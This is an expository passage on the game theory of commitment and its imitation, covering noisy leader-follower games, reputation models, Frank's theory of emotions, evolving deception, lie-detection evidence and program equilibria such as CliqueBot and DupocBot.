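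Huck and Müller tested the dispute with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each five-round session had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who never met the same partner twice. With 1% noise, the number of leaders playing S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session with 11 leaders it rose from 3 to 9. Followers who received a signal indicating S replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases.

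These results count against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. The followers mostly took the signals at face value, and the leaders learned that they did. A leader has good reason to commit to S, even with 10% noise, when followers respond this way without thinking much about her motives. At the experiment's payoffs, she can expect 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C.

Commitment can also lose its value if observing it takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including models of firms that choose quantities or prices, the leader can end up no better off than if nobody could observe her, even if looking lowers the follower's payoff only slightly. A follower who is sure of what the leader has done has no reason to check, so the leader can do something else. In Bagwell's small game, the leader can keep her advantage if both players randomize. If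 looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 95% of the time, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise replies with S without looking. The leader gets 5 on average whichever act she chooses.

*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) extends the analysis to leaders who can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any level of output. It defines a form of equilibrium that requires sensible play at every stage, and illustrates it with two competing firms that move one after the other, where the second sees only a noisy signal of the first firm's choice.

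### Earning trust by imitation

The leader has more to gain from playing S if later followers will hear about it. Suppose she plays Bagwell's game against a long series of followers, each of whom plays once. Each follower knows all her past choices but has to reply without seeing her current one. The followers think there is a 1% chance that she is a commitment type, meaning a player who always takes the same action whatever the payoffs, in this case S. In fact she is an ordinary leader with the payoffs in the table.

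A follower gains 1 by matching the leader's choice, whichever it is, so he replies with C only if he thinks the chance that she plays S is at most 50%. If she then plays S, the next follower's belief that she is a commitment type equals, by Bayes' rule, the previous belief divided by the probability that she would play S. Because that probability is at most 50%, the belief at least doubles.

If the belief starts at 1%, six such surprises raise it to at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. From then on, every follower thinks she will probably play S, and replies with S himself. The belief can't fall while she keeps playing S, so she meets at most six disbelieving followers, whatever order the followers come in. If the initial belief were one in a million, she would meet at most 19.

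She gets 3 instead of 5 from each disbeliever, so she loses at most 12 in total. Against 100 followers she gets at least 488, compared with 400 if she and all the followers play C. Even if she values each round 1% less than the round before, her weighted average payoff in an endless series is at least 4.88.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general version of this result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They define the Stackelberg strategy as the non-randomizing strategy the long-lived player would most like to commit to. If others assign any positive probability to her always playing it, her payoff in every equilibrium is above a lower bound that approaches the value of that commitment as she becomes more patient. In Bagwell's game, that value is 5.

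The idea goes back to work from 1982 on a puzzle about games with a known last round, which Mailath (2007) explains in *Reputation Effects*. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, both players defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that this changes if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other mechanically plays tit-for-tat. With enough rounds, two ordinary players then cooperate in most of them. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, used the same idea to explain how a chain store can deter competitors if it might be a "tough" type that always fights them.

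Bagwell's game can be solved in the same way for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there are 100 followers, who initially think there is a 1% chance that the leader is the commitment type. In one equilibrium, an ordinary leader plays S against the first 93, who all trust her. She reneges on the 94th, by playing C, with a probability of about 36%. If she hasn't reneged by then, she does so with a probability that rises from about a half to two-thirds over the next five followers, and she always reneges on the last. Her expected total payoff is 495.

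During the first 93 rounds, an ordinary leader and a commitment type would both play S, so her record gives the followers no evidence about her type, and they still think there is a 99% chance that she is ordinary. They trust her because they know an ordinary leader has too much to lose by playing C so early. An unbroken record becomes good evidence of commitment only near the end, when most ordinary leaders would have reneged. About one ordinary leader in 99 reaches the last follower with such a record.

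### A reputation for being fairly reliable

Levine and Fudenberg's result puts a lower limit on what the leader earns, but it doesn't require her to behave well. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) cites work by Li and Pei, whose model has many equilibria in which a patient leader rarely takes the action she could have built her reputation on. The paper itself finds that when each follower's memory is short enough, the theory gives much sharper predictions about how she behaves and how well the followers do.

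A leader might prefer a reputation for keeping her word only part of the time. In Bagwell's game, a follower is willing to reply with S if he thinks she plays S at least half the time. If she could convince everyone that she plays S just over half the time, she would get about 5.5 on average, compared with 5 if she were known to always play S.

This kind of reputation is harder to establish, because followers have to estimate a frequency from a limited record. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that a leader whose ideal commitment involves randomizing can lose a lot by using it, even if followers have a great many observations. Suppose each follower sees 100 of her past choices and replies with S if at least half of them were S. If she chooses S 50% of the time, she falls short in nearly half of the samples, and her average payoff is about 4.6. If she chooses S 60% of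 the time, she passes in about 98% of samples and averages about 5.4. An agent who wants to break some of her promises therefore needs to keep noticeably more of them than the followers require.

These calculations assume that followers see an accurate record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a player who may be able to erase past actions from the record. An honest type always takes the promised action and never erases anything, while an opportunistic type can break the promise and then erase that action. If the leader in Bagwell's game could do this, a follower who saw an unbroken run of S would not know how many plays of C had been erased, and the follower's belief would no longer have to double with each S.

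### Why false reputations fade

A false reputation can't last forever if followers see past choices only through noise. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a long-lived player who is either a commitment type or an ordinary type and who faces a series of short-lived followers. They assume that any signal can follow any action, but that a long enough record would reveal any fixed pattern of play. The followers almost surely learn the player's type eventually if the commitment type's action isn't one that an ordinary player would take in equilibrium in a single round.

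If an ordinary leader always imitated the commitment type perfectly, the signals would carry no information about her type, so a bad signal would not harm her reputation. If the followers' trust depended only on that reputation, she would then have no reason to keep playing S. She must therefore sometimes play C, which makes the signals informative.

Once the followers are confident that the leader is a commitment type, a single lapse does her little harm, because they will probably attribute a bad signal to noise. But the evidence from repeated lapses accumulates. Suppose the signals are 99% accurate and the followers know that an ordinary leader plays S 95% of the time. A commitment type produces bad signals in 1% of rounds, and an ordinary leader in 5.9%. If the followers begin 99% sure that an ordinary leader is a commitment type, after about 160 rounds they will typically be 99% sure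 that she isn't.

With perfect observation, by contrast, a reputation can last indefinitely. One lapse reveals that the leader is ordinary, and the followers can reply with C from then on. With noise, the followers can no longer clearly tell a perfect record from a broken one.

The result is consistent with the high payoffs that a patient player can expect from a reputation. Those payoffs are averages calculated at the start of the game, and they give most of their weight to the period before followers learn that she is pretending. A patient imitator can do very well for a long time, although followers who arrive late enough will know that she is an imitator.

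Cripps and colleagues suggest that a theory of lasting reputations needs a source of fresh uncertainty about types. For example, a restaurant might change owners without its customers noticing, so even a long record leaves some doubt about who runs it now. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) studies a related case in which the replacement of long-lived players depends on what happens in the game. The threat of replacement can motivate effort, and replacement can sort reliable players from unreliable ones. The paper examines when these two effects together ensure good long-run outcomes.

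*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies how much a very small amount of memory can discipline agents. Young agents meet older ones they will never see again, and others remember only whether an agent carries a stigma. Honest commitment types cooperate with partners who have no stigma and defect against those who do. A strategic young agent may cooperate so that she is treated well when she is older. But if she judges each act by the worst partner she could be facing, she always defects.

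The paper also examines whether a larger share of honest types always helps cooperation. One reason to doubt this is that the driver in the desert stops inspecting faces once about 92% of hitchhikers are committed, so any pretenders can then ride without paying.

### Is a perfect imitator still feigning?

Unlike a hitchhiker who plans to keep the $1,000, the leader who plays S against 93 followers in a row takes the full loss from the committed act each time, and those followers get exactly what a commitment type would have given them. She also does not mislead them about the odds that she is a commitment type, because they already think she is probably ordinary.

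Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, note that the line between commitment types and ordinary types is not clear. A player who always plays S can be described as caring only about playing S, which means she too is maximizing her payoff. She would then resemble MacIntosh's agent, who comes to prefer cooperation for its own sake. She differs from the imitator in what she would do if nobody's future trust were at stake.

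One could argue that the imitator's reputation is a commitment device. Suppose she faces an endless series of followers who see everything and will never trust her again if she plays C. She gains 1 now by reneging but loses 1 in every later round. If she values each round at least half as much as the one before, playing S is the better choice. Her future income then works like the house buyer's $5,000 forfeit, and she is committed in the same sense as he is. Causal decision theory recommends S even if her character does not change, because each choice affects how later followers treat her.

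This seems right as long as the penalty is large enough to bind her. She is still feigning an unconditional commitment to play S, but her narrower commitment to the present follower is real. In the series of 100, that narrower commitment ends at the 94th follower, when the trust she has left to lose is worth no more to her than one successful betrayal.

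## Do imitators drive out the truly committed?

Reputation models simply assume that some players are commitment types. But in real life, a person who keeps a promise that no longer benefits them gives up something an imitator would retain by breaking it. If evolution favours whoever does best, or people copy them, one might expect imitators to replace the committed entirely.

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions help to prevent imitators from driving out the truly committed. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his proposal that guilt can stop a person from cheating even when she calculates that she would gain by it. He also proposed that anger can make her punish a cheat even when doing so leaves her worse off.

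Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* repeats one of Frank's examples, in which two friends think about opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the accounts. The cook could exaggerate the cost of the food, and the accountant could falsify the books. If each would feel too guilty to cheat, and each can tell this about the other, they can safely go into business.

Anger works in a similar way for threats. *Explaining Tastes*, a teaching guide to one of Frank's textbooks, gives the example of a petty theft. Prosecuting the thief may be irrational, but a thief who believes that his victim will pursue him no matter what has a reason to steal from somebody else. The guide adds that a national leader with a known taste for retaliation deters attacks, but may retaliate, with heavy losses, after an attack that nobody intended.

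Emotions help in this way only if other people can detect them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, notes that a blush can embarrass a liar, but that someone known to blush has a great advantage where trust matters. Parfit's motorist blushes when he lies but feels no guilt about breaking his word. If he felt guilty enough to pay when he got home, he could make his promise sincerely and get his lift. An imitator feels no guilt either, but he looks sincere.

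### The price of checking

Frank's theory does not predict that honest people will take over completely. *Explaining Tastes* shows why with an example in which cooperators and defectors look alike, but anyone can pay 1 for goggles that tell them apart. Before subtracting the price of the goggles, the payoffs from working with a partner are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
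| **A cooperator gets** | 6 | 0 |
| **A defector gets** | 8 | 4 |

Cooperators who buy goggles work only with each other, and each gets 6 − 1 = 5. The defectors have to work with one another and get 4, so the cooperators become more common.

As cooperators become more common, the goggles become less useful. If a share r of the population cooperates, a cooperator who takes a partner at random can expect 6r. Once r exceeds 5/6, this is more than the 5 they get with goggles, so cooperators stop buying them. Defectors can then exploit cooperators, and their average payoff rises from 4 to 4 + 4r, which is more than 7. Defectors become more common until r falls back to 5/6 and cooperators start buying goggles again. The population therefore stays near a mix of five cooperators to one defector.

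The mix depends on the cost of checking. If cheated cooperators get nothing, cooperators stop checking once their share of the population exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the cost of checking to the payoff from mutual cooperation. If mutual cooperation is worth 4 instead of 6, and checking still costs 1, the threshold is 75%. Lowering the cost of checking raises the threshold.

Defectors survive in this model without disguising themselves, because their victims save money by not checking. Similarly, pretenders in the desert get lifts from a driver who no longer bothers to inspect faces. But in a variation from the guide, two defectors who work together get 5.5 each, while cooperators with goggles still get 5. Defectors then do better whatever the mix of the two, so the cooperators die out.

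The goggles are always accurate, which is a generous assumption if they represent a person's ability to read faces. Suppose instead that they correctly identify every cooperator but misidentify some defectors as cooperators. People meet potential partners at random until they find a willing one, and defectors are willing to work with anyone. With the original payoffs, cooperators then do better than defectors only in the following ranges.

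| Defectors who pass as cooperators | Cooperators do better if their share is |
|---|---|
| 0% | below 83% |
| 5% | between 21% and 82% |
| 10% | between 42% and 70% |
| 12% | never |

Even a small error rate therefore changes the result. If 10% of defectors pass, cooperators can hold about 70% of the population, but only if they start with more than about 42%. If more than about 11.4% pass, defectors do better whatever the population mix and drive the cooperators out.

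### False beards and secret handshakes

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, the ability to recognise the mark in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of such a mark. The carriers gain by helping each other, but an imitator, a mutant with the beard and no tendency to help, would gain more. As these "false beards" spread, the mark stops being evidence that its carrier will help, and helping dies out.

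Critics have argued that Frank's formal model of emotions has the same weakness. The model includes only honest people, who tend to look honest, and dishonest people, who tend to look dishonest. It leaves out dishonest people who are as likely to look honest as honest people are. They would be treated like honest people and also profit from cheating.

Frank's defenders can reply that the emotion causes both the behaviour and its visible sign. A mutant could easily keep a green beard while losing the tendency to help, but if the same feeling makes a person blush and keeps her honest, a mutation that removed the feeling would also remove the blush. This makes imitation harder than the beard example suggests, though something other than the feeling could still produce the same expression. Actors, for example, weep convincingly without being bereaved. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution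 of Deception and Preferences*, quote the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who warn against assuming that mimicry is impossible when there are many examples of it in animals and people.

Robson had earlier described how a signal could help cooperation get started, a mechanism that became known as the "secret handshake". In his account, applied to the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of Gauthier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, everyone at first defects and gets 1. A few mutants then appear who give a signal that nobody else notices or responds to. They cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect against everybody else.

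If the mutants make up a share s of the population, they average 1 + s, while everybody else still gets 1. The mutants do better however rare they are, so they spread.

A second kind of mutant gives the handshake and then defects. She gets 3 from each true handshaker and 1 from anyone else, so she averages 1 + 2s, where s is the true handshakers' share of the population, and spreads faster than they do. If these imitators make up a share i, the true handshakers' average falls to 1 + s − i. Once imitators outnumber true handshakers, the true handshakers do worse than the old defectors, who don't use the signal. The handshake soon becomes worthless, although a new signal could start the process again.

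In some other games, the handshake has a lasting effect. Suppose a population has settled on the worse of two conventions, such as a poor meeting place, and nobody has a reason to deviate alone from either one. Mutants with a handshake can switch to the better convention among themselves and spread until everyone follows it. The change lasts because nobody gains by giving the signal and then going to the wrong place.

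### When the ability to deceive evolves too

These examples fix in advance how well imitators can hide. Heller and Mohlin let that ability evolve along with people's preferences. Each individual in their model has a level of cognitive sophistication and preferences that can differ from what is materially good for her. Higher levels of sophistication require more resources. Individuals meet at random, and those who do better materially become more common.

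When two people at different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she knows what he wants and can make him believe anything she likes about what she will do. He then chooses what is best by his own preferences, given this false belief. If she fails, or if they are at the same level, they see each other's preferences, and each makes the best response to what the other will do.

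Heller and Mohlin call a population stable if no small group of newcomers can do better than the people already there. They prove that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, people in a stable population always behave efficiently, maximising the two players' total payoff. Part of the proof is a "secret handshake" argument. If the most sophisticated people behaved inefficiently with each other, newcomers could imitate them in all their other dealings, behave efficiently among themselves, and do better. This is true however easy it is to deceive people.

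The result does not guarantee that a stable population exists. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, and someone who fools a cooperator gains 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Heller and Mohlin compare this gain with what they call the effective cost of deception:

effective cost = cost of a higher cognitive level ÷ chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level

Mutual cooperation is stable if the gain from defecting is no larger than the lowest ratio among the higher levels.

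For example, suppose the best available level costs 0.3 and fools a person at the lowest level 25% of the time. The effective cost is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so cooperation is stable. A deceiver would gain an average of 0.25 per meeting, less than the 0.3 cost of the ability. If she could fool people half the time, the effective cost would fall to 0.6, and cooperation would no longer be stable because her average gain of 0.5 would exceed the same 0.3 cost.

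In the stable case, nobody develops the ability to deceive, and there are no imitators. This differs from the mix in Frank's model because people at the same level can read each other without effort. They never have a reason to stop checking, so a defector without any special skill can't go unnoticed when cooperators are common. In the population that Heller and Mohlin use to prove the result, people cooperate only with others who always cooperate, and they punish anyone they can see is different.

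When deception takes too little effort, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population. Even mutual defection isn't stable, because players who recognize each other by a secret handshake can cooperate among themselves and do better than the defectors. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population might cycle forever between times when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and times when people at several levels of sophistication coexist and often behave inefficiently.

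Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception* describes a simulation that shows some of this movement. Up to 36 million players on a square grid each played against their four neighbours and could switch strategies. Some always defected. Others cooperated unless they detected a defector. A third group, the deceivers, gave up some of their payoff to defect without being detected. In one run, the cooperators spread by displacing ordinary defectors, then declined as the deceivers spread.

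In these simulations, deception sometimes became more effective when keeping up the disguise lowered deceivers' payoffs more. One possible reason is that a larger penalty helps ordinary defectors, who have no disguise, outcompete deceivers. Cooperators easily displace ordinary defectors, so the remaining deceivers have more victims.

Competing to deceive one another can also use up most of what people gain by deception. Heller and Mohlin give an example based on rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Being at the second cognitive level reduces a player's payoff by 1, but she can always fool someone at the first. In one stable population, nearly everybody is at the second level, so players seldom meet anyone they can fool. On average they win almost nothing from the game, and they still have the 1 deducted. A player who dropped to the first level would avoid the deduction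 but lose to nearly everyone she met.

The favorable result for cooperation depends heavily on how well players can read each other when no one is deceiving. Heller and Mohlin also consider a version in which each player sees the other's type only with some probability and otherwise learns nothing. If that probability is even slightly below 1, mutual cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however much deception reduces a player's payoff, and such games have no stable population. Mutual cooperation might still be common for long periods, but we can't conclude from the model that it would last.

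The model also treats the ability to deceive and the ability to avoid being deceived as a single skill. Heller and Mohlin defend this as a reasonable simplification, since both depend on understanding other minds. But the simplification leaves out people who are much better at looking honest than at judging honesty in others, and a feigned commitment would suit them best.

### Games in which pretence gains nothing

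Some critics reject the idea of readable dispositions altogether. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accuses both Frank and Gauthier of the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and remarks that newspapers are full of successful deceit. *Emotions as strategic signals* likewise interprets Frank as relying on a version of constrained maximization, regards the objections to that idea as devastating, and asks what might be left of his theory without it.

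Emotional signals are more credible in an assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The usual example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag if both stay, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter who plans to leave will get the hare whether or not his partner stays, so he has no reason to feign commitment.

Players in a stag hunt can have trouble trusting each other even when they are honest. In *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, Quillien (2020) analyses a stag hunt in which neither player knows how much the other values the stag. Each player's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the hare is worth w to both, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

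A player who values the stag only slightly more than the hare will leave, because the partner might leave too. The partner knows this and becomes more cautious, which gives the player another reason to leave. Quillien shows that if w is above 1/4, this distrust grows until nobody ever stays. If w is 0.2, it is stable for players to stay when they value the stag at more than about 0.28, but it is also stable for everyone to always leave.

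Quillien then lets the players send each other gifts before they choose. Someone who is going to leave would only lose by sending a gift, so only those who might stay send one. Suppose the hare is worth 0.3, which is enough that no one would stay without a signal, and sending a gift lowers the sender's payoff by 0.01. In one stable outcome, players who value the stag at more than about 0.31 send a gift, and they stay if they also receive one. About 47% of pairs then hunt together.

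This gift means "I will stay if you sent one too". Under the only other kind of convention Quillien finds stable, it means "I will stay whether or not you sent one". Free signals are less powerful. They can help a population move from everyone leaving to a better outcome that already exists, but they can't create a cooperative outcome when the hare is too tempting.

The restaurant partners may be playing either kind of game. If the accountant's only alternative is to take another job, he gains nothing by making the cook believe that he will stay. But if he plans to steal from the restaurant, he needs the cook to stay, so a small gift is worth giving. The hitchhiker is like the thief because she needs the driver's help before she can renege. Quillien's result therefore explains how people can signal that they won't desert a partner, but not how they can signal that they won't exploit one.

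### Do people behave as if they were committed?

We can judge Frank's theory by whether people make the sacrifices it predicts. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the proposal or reject it and leave both with nothing. Suppose they have 4 euros to divide. A responder who cares only about money would accept 1 euro, so the proposer has no reason to offer more. If the responder is visibly committed to rejecting anything below 2 euros, the proposer does best to offer 2.

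In a simple version of the trust game, one player can keep 3 euros or send them to a partner, who receives double. A selfish partner would keep all 6, so the first player sends nothing. If the partner is visibly committed to returning 4, the first player sends the money and both gain, ending up with 4 and 2 euros instead of 3 and 0.

People in experiments do reject low offers and return money. The rejections are especially hard to explain as kindness, because they hurt both players, but anger would explain them. The rejections also show that commitment need not serve the common good. A committed partner in the trust game makes both players richer, while a committed responder in the ultimatum game only gets a larger share of a fixed sum. If proposers can choose whom to deal with, her commitment may even put her at a disadvantage, since they would prefer a responder who rejects fewer offers.

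This evidence suggests that people have tendencies which would be useful as commitments, but not that others can see who has them. In an anonymous experiment, the proposer can't see the responder's face. He has to rely on how often people in general reject low offers, so a responder who is willing to reject gets the same proposal as one who would accept anything. When she rejects an offer, she alone loses the money, while all responders benefit because proposers expect low offers to be rejected more often. Frank's theory requires that people outside the laboratory can tell these two kinds of responder apart.

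Binmore offers a different explanation, that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they meet the same partners again and others punish cheats. When the Orma, an East African people, played a game about contributing to a common fund, the anthropologist's assistants at once recognised it as *harambee*, their institution for village projects such as building a school. Villagers who don't contribute to a real harambee face penalties. The game had none, but players may have followed the familiar rule anyway.

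If that is right, cooperation should fade as people get used to a game without penalties. Binmore reports that a little over half of players cooperate in their first prisoner's dilemma. In experiments on contributions to a common fund, about 90% of players end up contributing nothing when they play repeatedly against new opponents.

The decline in cooperation is a problem for the view that most first-time cooperators have a fixed commitment to cooperate. It is less of a problem for Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate, and so would also stop after meeting enough defectors. Behaviour in the ultimatum game, by contrast, changes little over ten or so rounds. Binmore replies that this game has many equilibria, including some in which responders reject low offers, so players whose habits already fit one of them are under little pressure to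 change.

### Can people tell the types apart?

People seem to differ in how selfishly they behave. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, report several studies suggesting that economists behave more selfishly than other people. Whether strangers can notice such differences matters for Frank's theory.

The same three researchers tested this in another experiment from 1993. Participants talked with two strangers for half an hour. They then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each stranger and predicted what that stranger would do. The predictions were clearly better than chance, which supports Frank's claim that strangers can learn something useful about each other in a short meeting.

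The accuracy of such predictions is easy to misread. If 70% of players cooperate, someone who predicts cooperation every time is right 70% of the time without detecting anything. The important figures for the models are t, the acceptance rate for cooperators, and f, the acceptance rate for defectors who try to pass as cooperators.

A face may also reveal a decision more readily than it reveals character. In 2007, Jan Verplaetse and colleagues showed people photographs of players in a prisoner's dilemma. The viewers could pick out the defectors better than chance from photographs taken while the players were deciding, but not from neutral portraits. Such a cue would not help the driver in the desert much, since the hitchhiker makes her final decision in the city.

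The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports on lie detection, with more than 24,000 judges who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If a driver were exactly as good as these judges, t would be 0.61 and f would be 0.53.

These detection rates are far too low to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas above. With evenly spaced payoffs, Gauthier's condition requires t to be more than twice f even when almost everyone is constrained, but here t is only about 1.15 times f. In the goggles model, cooperators die out if more than 11.4% of defectors pass as cooperators, and here 53% of liars go undetected.

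The hitchhiker has much less trouble, because at these rates she still does better to commit. A free commitment to pay the driver is worth 0.61 × $999,000 = $609,390 to her, while pretending is worth 0.53 × $1,000,000 = $530,000. The advantage of committing has shrunk from about $979,000 to about $79,000. Even a driver who judges this poorly should trust the hitchhikers he believes as long as at least 9% of all hitchhikers are committed, given the same $900 gain and $100 loss as before.

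The difference again comes from how much an agent gives up by keeping the agreement. The hitchhiker gives up a thousandth of the gain from being trusted, while a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma with evenly spaced payoffs gives up half of what a defector gains from being trusted. Weak detection can therefore protect a commitment only when keeping it means giving up a small part of the gain from being trusted.

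The lie-detection figures probably understate how well people can judge a potential business partner. Most of the judges knew nothing about the person they were judging, and had no chance to ask questions or talk to her acquaintances. But the liars were mostly ordinary people. Someone who makes a living by feigning commitment would have more practice, and could choose her victims.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports Frank's argument that people should invest more in scrutiny the more they stand to lose from cheats. But cheats also have an incentive to improve, so detection and deception could both evolve for generations without either side getting ahead.

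### Cooperating without looking

People can also judge commitment from how someone decides. A friend who agrees to help at once seems more reliable than one who first asks how long it will take, even if both end up helping. The second friend has shown that she would probably refuse if helping were too much trouble.

Game theorists have studied this with a game in which an envelope shows how much a player would gain by betraying her partner. Suppose she would gain 2 on four days out of five and 20 on the rest, and keeping his trust is worth 10 to her. If she opens the envelope, she will cooperate when she sees 2 and betray him when she sees 20. If she leaves it closed, betrayal would gain her 5.6 on average, which is less than 10, so she always cooperates.

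Her partner gains 1 whenever she cooperates and loses 10 when she betrays him. If she looks in the envelope, he loses an average of 1.2 a day and should leave, but if she doesn't, he gains 1 every day and should stay. So he has good reason to care whether she looks, even on days when she would have cooperated anyway.

A causal decision theorist would leave the envelope closed if her partner was watching, because she would lose his trust by looking. Even without guilt or a fixed disposition, not knowing the size of the temptation works as a commitment device, because she can't pick out the days on which she would gain by betraying him. She could feign this commitment only by looking in secret. If her partner never found out, she would gain 10 by betraying him on the fifth day, or an average of 2 a day.

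In experiments published in 2016, Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether people use this kind of signal. Participants decided whether to pay to help someone else, and could check the price first. Others then decided how much money to entrust to them. Participants were more likely to help without checking the price when others could see whether they had checked, so some of them did it to impress others. Those who helped without checking were trusted more, but they also returned more of the money than other participants did.

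## Can commitment be faked when players can read each other's programs?

Most of the detectors discussed so far rely on indirect evidence, such as a face, a gift or a record of past choices. In a program game, players can inspect each other's decision procedures directly. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other program and then chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz, who developed this model in 2004, called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

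### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Suppose your opponent submits CliqueBot, and the payoffs are again 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

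| You submit | CliqueBot | Your program | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| A copy with one extra space | defects | defects | 1 |
| A copy with a hidden line that makes it defect | defects | defects | 1 |
| "Always defect" | defects | defects | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | defects | cooperates | 0 |

To get 3, you would need CliqueBot to cooperate while your program defects. CliqueBot cooperates only if your program's text is identical to its own, but an identical program follows the same rule and so cooperates too. If you change the text at all, CliqueBot defects, and you get 1 at most. An identical copy is therefore your best reply, and the same is true for your opponent, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. The acceptance rates are t = 1 and f = 0.

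A causal decision theorist who expects to face CliqueBot will submit CliqueBot too, because the text of her program causes the other program to cooperate or defect. Neither player needs goodwill for this. In the earlier case, the agent played against an existing copy of herself, which she could no longer influence.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium as well. If your opponent submits "always defect", nothing you submit can get you more than 1.

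CliqueBot can reject honest partners. If two people wrote the same rule with different variable names, their programs would defect against each other. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues proposed a more tolerant program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A program that is going to defect cannot pass this test, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

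Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is generous enough. This is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Anyone can verify this conditional by reading the code, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the statement is provable, and both programs find the proof. Duclaux and colleagues verified this result with the proof checker Lean.

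DupocBot may still defect against some cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent, which it tries to identify by proof search. The program cooperates with DupocBot only because this search fails, and DupocBot would need a short proof of that failure to cooperate in return. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. So f is zero for DupocBot too, but t may be below 1 for programs whose cooperation is hard to prove.

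### The commitment folk theorem

The same approach works with devices other than computer programs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, both get the cooperative payoff, and neither can gain by switching.

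The theorem concerns devices that are "voluntary", meaning that each player can still play the original game without committing. For every action in the original game, a player must have a neutral option that takes that action whatever device the other player has chosen. The other player's device must also be unable to respond to which of these options she picked. In the divorce, a flexible lawyer can see that the other spouse has no lawyer, but not whether she will cooperate.

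Kalai and colleagues prove that for any game with two players and finitely many actions, there is a set of voluntary devices that makes a wide range of average payoffs possible in equilibrium. With these devices, the game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the other did his best to hold her payoff down.

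In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can always get at least 1, so the theorem covers both the outcome where each gets 2 and a lopsided one where one player averages 2.5 and the other 1. In the lopsided outcome, both cooperate half the time, and one exploits the other the rest of the time. To choose between these fairly, each player's device includes a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to select the outcome. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other's number is random. If a player's device specifies a different plan, the other's device holds her payoff down as punishment.

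The theorem shows what commitment could achieve, but not which outcome to expect. Players still have to settle on the same plan, and Kalai and colleagues suggest they could do this by talking beforehand, even if nothing they say is binding.

Devices in this model respond to each other, not to the resulting actions, which avoids contradictions. If two shops both promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises, so each advertisement must instead specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might place. Wärneryd proved that players cannot respond in every possible way to each other's complete strategies, but that proof does not apply here because the model allows only a fixed set of devices.

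### Is the program on show the one that acts?

Players can't feign commitment in these games because the games assume that the program others read is the one that will act, and that nobody can swap it in between. The version of Newcomb's problem where the player submits code makes the same assumption. Unlike the hitchhiker, who can still choose whether to pay after reaching the city, a player who has submitted a program has no later choice to make.

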